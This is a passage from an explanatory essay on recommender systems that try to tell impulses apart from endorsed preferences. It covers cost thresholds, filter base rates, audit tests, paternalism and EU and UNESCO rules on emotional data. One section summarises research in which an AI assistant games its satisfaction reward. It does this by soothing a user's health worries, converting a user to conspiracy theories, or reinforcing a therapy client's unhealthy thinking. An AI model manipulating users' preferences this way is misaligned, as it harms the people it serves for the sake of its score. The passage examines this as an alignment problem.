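The closest evidence from real people comes from experiments that asked them about the two quantities directly. Khambatta and colleagues' readers accepted articles matched to their "ideal" preferences less often than articles matched to their "actual" ones, but felt better off for reading them, which is the trade-off that Anwar and colleagues' model predicts. The recommender that Carroll and colleagues tested on film fans also separates two quantities, predicted engagement and how well an item matches a written request. A platform could combine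 the approaches by asking people which items they value and comparing their answers with the items it labels as enriching.

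## Acting on uncertain signals and testing the separation

A model that estimates impulse and value separately still produces guesses. It might estimate a 40% chance that the late-night viewer endorses tonight's clips. How the app should respond depends on that probability and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### Five responses to a doubtful signal

An app can learn from a signal by letting it change later recommendations, or hold the signal and learn from it only if the same preference appears again in a calmer setting. It can also ask the person about the signal, ignore it by keeping the record but never training on it, or delete the record.

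Whichever it does, the app can still play the clip a viewer taps at one in the morning without treating the tap as a reason to offer more clips tomorrow.

To compare the responses, let p be the probability that the person endorses the preference. L is the cost of learning from a preference they don't endorse, and D is the cost of discarding one they do. On average,

cost of learning = (1 − p) × L

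cost of discarding = p × D

Asking incurs a fixed loss, A, for the interruption and any upset it causes. We assume for simplicity that people answer correctly. The values in this table are invented, but they show how much the results differ between the two cases.

| | The viewer's clips | The parent's image of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of learning from an unendorsed signal (L) | 1 | 50 |
| Cost of discarding an endorsed one (D) | 1 | 1 |
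| Cost of asking (A) | 0.1 | 5 |
| Discard if p is | below 10% | below 98% |
| Ask if p is | between 10% and 90% | never |
| Learn if p is | above 90% | above 98% |

At 40%, the app should ask the viewer. If it has already used its one or two questions for the week, it can hold the signal and release it if the viewer also picks clips on a free afternoon. The app should show the options in random order that afternoon, because the viewer may otherwise pick whatever comes first. Held signals also need to expire so that the app doesn't accumulate guesses about the viewer.

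Asking the new parent about the thought would do harm by drawing attention to it, and discarding the signal loses almost nothing. Even the 98% threshold for learning is too permissive, because the formula treats serving an endorsed wish as harmless, and no app should serve a wish to hurt a child. Holding the signal would also be a mistake, because obsessions recur, sometimes in quiet moments, and the app might release the signal the second time the thought appeared.

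That leaves ignoring the signal or deleting it. The app should delete the parent's record, because an ignored record stays on a server, where a later model could train on it or a court could demand it. The viewer's record is less sensitive, and keeping it lets the viewer correct a wrong classification. For imagined speech, the keyword lock already causes the system to ignore the signal by default.

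Deletion means the app will not notice the rare parent who intends harm, but a jump in pulse could not identify that parent anyway. If a parent tells a chatbot that they plan to hurt their child, a person should respond to that statement whatever the preference model does.

### What a good filter lets through

Like the decoder that detects robot errors, a filter can classify most urges correctly even though most of those it passes are unendorsed. Suppose a device detects 1,000 urges, of which the person endorses 50. If the filter passes 90% of the endorsed urges and 10% of the rest, it passes 45 endorsed urges and 95 others. About 68% of the urges the system learns from are then unendorsed.

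A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Each independent check of this quality multiplies the odds of endorsement by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds start at 50 to 950, rise to 45 to 95 after one check, and reach 40.5 to 9.5 after two.

| Checks | Endorsed urges passed | Unendorsed urges passed | Unendorsed share of what the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 95% |
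| One | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| Two, with independent errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19% |
| Two, with half-shared errors | 42.75 | 52.25 | 55% |
| Two, with identical errors | 45 | 95 | 68% |

In the half-shared row, the second check repeats the first check's result for half of the urges and judges the other half independently, so it removes fewer than half of the impulses that the first check let through. If the two checks make identical errors, the second removes no more impulses and only makes the builder more confident.

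Pulse and skin conductance would probably share many errors, since alarm and excitement raise both. A viewer asked two questions at one in the morning answers both in the same mood. A late-night choice and an answer two days later have less in common, although shame could distort both. Builders can measure the overlap using signals that people later classified for themselves as endorsed or unendorsed. They should calculate what share of the unendorsed signals wrongly passed by the first check also passed the second. That share would be 10% if the errors were independent, and it is 55% in the half-shared row.

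The second check also has a price. Two independent checks discard 9.5 of the 50 real preferences, compared with five for one check.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the urges people endorse. A rate of 5% might be realistic for raw signals from a headset, but Hofmann's group found that only about a third of everyday desires conflict with another goal. If people endorsed the other two-thirds, a single check on 1,000 desires would pass 600 endorsed ones and only 33 others but discard 67 endorsed ones, so the builder's main concern would be the lost preferences.

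### Four tests for an outside assessor

A company that says its system separates impulses from endorsed preferences should be able to show this to a regulator, an auditor or a sceptical customer. An assessor could reasonably ask for four tests.

The most direct test is to predict which choices people will later endorse, using people whose data the builder left out of training entirely. The filter classifies their choices as impulses or endorsed preferences, and days or months later the same people say which choices they stand behind. If the builder held out only some of each person's evenings, the model could memorise that a particular viewer regrets clips and look accurate without having learned anything that applies to new users.

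Overall accuracy is a bad score for this test. In the base-rate example, the single filter classifies 900 of the 1,000 urges correctly, but a program that rejected everything would get 950 right. The assessor should instead measure what share of the passed signals people endorse, and what share of the endorsed signals the filter passes. The filter fails if it does no better than a crude rule such as "distrust everything after midnight", or if it performs much worse on new people. Good engagement figures would not make up for either failure. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which measures of engagement and diversity do not show whether a recommender is performing well once people's preferences can change.

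Another test uses time pressure to produce impulses. The experimenter rushes a random half of the volunteers, much as Agan and colleagues did with film choices, and later lets everyone revisit their choices without a time limit. If people reverse 30 of every 100 rushed choices and 10 of every 100 unhurried ones, haste accounts for about 20 of the 30 reversals in the rushed group. The filter should then have flagged more choices in that group, mostly ones that people later reversed.

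A filter fails the test if it flags equally many choices in both groups, because it has missed the impulses. It also fails if it flags every rushed choice, because it is then detecting only time pressure and would discard the 70 choices that people kept. The experimenter also needs to confirm that the time pressure worked, because rushing people did not increase their bias in one of Agan and colleagues' experiments. A filter that passes can detect haste, but it may still miss a craving that lasts all evening.

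The third test reports results separately for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and people with addictions, because an average would hide a failure in either group. If 2% of users had one of these conditions and the filter were 90% accurate for everyone else but only 50% accurate for them, its overall accuracy would still be 89.2%.

For people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the filter fails if it counts the twentieth search for reassurance as a strong preference. It also fails if it treats every sign of distress as rejection, since an anxious parent may sincerely want advice on childcare. For people with an addiction, the filter fails if it accepts cravings because they are frequent and the person has stopped resisting them. It also fails if it distrusts everything the person wants, so that someone recovering from a gambling problem no longer gets news about the football team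 they love. The experimenter should recruit these participants through clinics, with their consent, because an app that guessed its users' diagnoses would create a new risk.

Finally, the assessor should count the real preferences that the filter wrongly discards. A company that asks users only about what it recommended will never find them, so it also has to ask about a large random sample of discarded signals. In the base-rate example, the single filter discards 860 urges, five of which the person endorses, and a sample of 100 would include none of those five more than half the time.

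The total can look acceptable even when the losses fall on a few people. A filter fails this test if it mostly discards the preferences of nurses who finish work at 1 a.m., or of users whose interests carry a stigma. The count also requires records that an app should normally delete, so the company would have to limit the test to volunteers who let it keep their data for a fixed period.

### When the app changes what people endorse

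A system can pass the test of later endorsement by changing what its users approve of, and any definition that relies on a later state has this weakness.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she endorses the result, though it would have horrified her at the start.

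The paper models this with preferences that can change at each step, partly because of what the system does. In its simplest case, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100, so five rounds total +300. If the system scores each round by what Bob thinks at the time, converting him is the best strategy for any run longer than two rounds.

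Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he already believed in them, the system would keep feeding them to him. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about a therapy chatbot that learns a client's initial preferences and keeps encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that the client would otherwise have come to question.

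"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The mathematics also cannot show whether a particular influence is bad. If the rewards of −100 and +100 described someone who hated their first piano lessons and came to love playing, the same strategy would look like good teaching.

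An app could change a viewer's tastes without anyone intending it. Curmei and colleagues review evidence for the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. In one experiment, each extra viewing of an invented product raised people's ratings of its proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In their model, each item shown moves a person's tastes a fixed fraction of the way towards that item. If that fraction were 2%, 100 clips would close 87% of the gap between the viewer's tastes and the clips.

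Repetition can also make something less enjoyable. In another experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people's happiness with a song dropped by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song. They caution that their models need testing against real data before anyone applies them to real systems. Builders therefore can't predict which way an app will shift its users' preferences and have to measure it.

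### Wanting to want something else

People sometimes welcome a change in what they like. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "meta-preferences" for preferences about one's own preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires. People also care how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about it but object to acquiring the same taste through manipulation.

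*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one of its two authors, who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to like mushrooms would be helping him. The paper uses the term "guilty pleasure" for something a person likes but wishes they didn't, which describes the viewer's clips. An app can remove the conflict by weakening either the pleasure or the guilt, and a test that measured only whether the viewer was still in conflict would count both as success.

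Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they acknowledge that a recommender could aim to change those too. Asking users what they want to want is therefore an incomplete safeguard. The builder needs to compare users with people the recommender has not influenced.

The paper describes two baselines from earlier research. One is what the user would have preferred if they had never met the system. The other is how their preferences would have drifted if the system had shown them random recommendations. Nobody can observe either one for a person who is already using the app, but a builder can estimate both by assigning new users at random to three groups. One group waits three months for access, another gets the app with clips and lessons in random order, and the third gets the full system. Everyone judges the same descriptions of an evening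 at the start and again at the end. The results might look like this:

| Group | Endorse an evening of clips at the start | Endorse it after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 30% | 31% |
| App with random order | 30% | 38% |
| Full system | 30% | 55% |

The comparison with the waiting list would expose manufactured endorsement. Endorsement rises by 25 points among users of the full system and by one point among people on the waiting list, who don't have the app, so the app accounts for about 24 points. Based on the random-order group, the clips alone explain about seven of those points, and the way the system chooses them explains the remaining 17.

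The descriptions have to be identical because people using the full system may be having better evenings, and they would then approve of their own evenings more even if their standards had not changed. Random assignment matters because people who never sign up for a video app probably differ from those who do. The builder must also follow up everyone who quits, since those who stay are likely to be the ones who came to like it. Even people on the waiting list will not have untouched preferences, because they will spend three months using other apps.

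Such an experiment can show that the app changed people, but not whether they welcome the change. Ashton and Franklin make this objection to both baselines. The builder should therefore ask everyone at the start, "Would you like to become more comfortable with evenings like this?" If most of those who later changed had said no, the higher endorsement rate is a reason to withdraw the system.

### The charge of paternalism

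A filter lets a company decide which of its users' desires count. Someone who has enjoyed a lazy evening may resent software that classifies the evening as a lapse. A company could also claim to serve users' endorsed preferences while promoting whatever earns it more, such as a course subscription.

Franklin and colleagues also point out that trusting the reflective self over the emotional one is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives. This is a problem for the many theories that define people's real interests as what they would want with full information, no pressure and enough time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If the viewer loves the clips and feels only a faint duty to study, the app should keep showing the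 clips.

The best reply to the charge is that users can see what the filter does, correct it and switch it off. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should tell people what it has learned about them, with examples from their history. In their example, a system infers a taste for 1970s musicals and treats the viewing as an anomaly if the user says the inference is wrong. The viewer's app could show the message "We don't use what you watch after midnight to choose your recommendations", with buttons to keep, change or end the rule.

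The company can add that leaving out the filter would not be neutral either, because the app would then weigh a tap at two in the morning the same as any other choice. That is also a decision about which desires count, and users are less likely to notice it.

This defence fails if the controls are too hard to use in practice, and people rarely use the ones that recommenders already offer. Franklin and colleagues discuss "sludge", meaning obstacles that serve a company's interests instead of the user's. An off switch five menus deep would be an example. Turning the filter off should take no more effort than turning it on, and the company should publish how many people turn it off.

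The filter affects only what the app learns, so a viewer who switched it off at one in the morning would get no extra clips that night. The viewer would be more tempted to remove a block on watching, because that would give them the clips immediately.

Openness needs more care in the parent's case. A screen that listed "violent thoughts" among the ignored signals would be cruel, and dangerous if somebody else saw it. The company can publish the general rule that it deletes certain kinds of signals without listing the signals it deleted for any user.

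The reply also doesn't cover refusals that protect people from harm, such as not suggesting a starvation diet to someone with anorexia, because letting the person switch off the refusal would defeat its purpose.

### Rules on neural and emotional data

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers recordings of the nervous system and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart-rate variability and skin conductance. A smartwatch that used such data to estimate the parent's feelings would therefore be covered.

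The Recommendation advises governments to require explicit opt-in, or another legal basis, before anyone collects or shares such data, except in life-threatening emergencies. It also calls for simple opt-out features on consumer devices with neural sensors, and for use at work to be strictly voluntary. It asks governments to address the ethical and human rights questions raised by recommender systems, nudging and marketing during sleep. The Recommendation doesn't bind companies directly, because UNESCO recommendations are non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies (UN News, 2025).

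The European Union's AI Act is binding. The text published by the Council of the European Union defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret biometric data broadly enough to include brain waves, heartbeats, eye tracking and the way a person types. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

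On this reading, a filter that used a headset to infer a craving would probably count as emotion recognition. A filter that relied on what people chose and wrote would not count, because the Commission says that inferring emotions from the content of a text does not involve biometric data. Detecting tiredness doesn't count either, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A university could not use a student's pulse to infer that a lecture bored them. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

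Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups. Where appropriate, they must also report how well a system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. If a company marketed its filter to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, this requirement could support a demand for separate results for them.

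The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes emotion recognition. Private companies whose systems are on the market before then will have to comply only if they later change the design significantly. According to the National Law Review, the duty to tell people about an emotion recognition system was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

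The Act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and testing before a product reaches the market. The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company that tested a brain-signal filter on people using an app at home could not rely on it. Data protection law applies in either case.

Manufactured endorsement could fall under the Act's separate ban on manipulation. The Commission says that this ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example when a system learns to manipulate people because training on human feedback rewarded it. But the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An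 app that slowly made the viewer content with evenings of clips would probably not meet all of these conditions.
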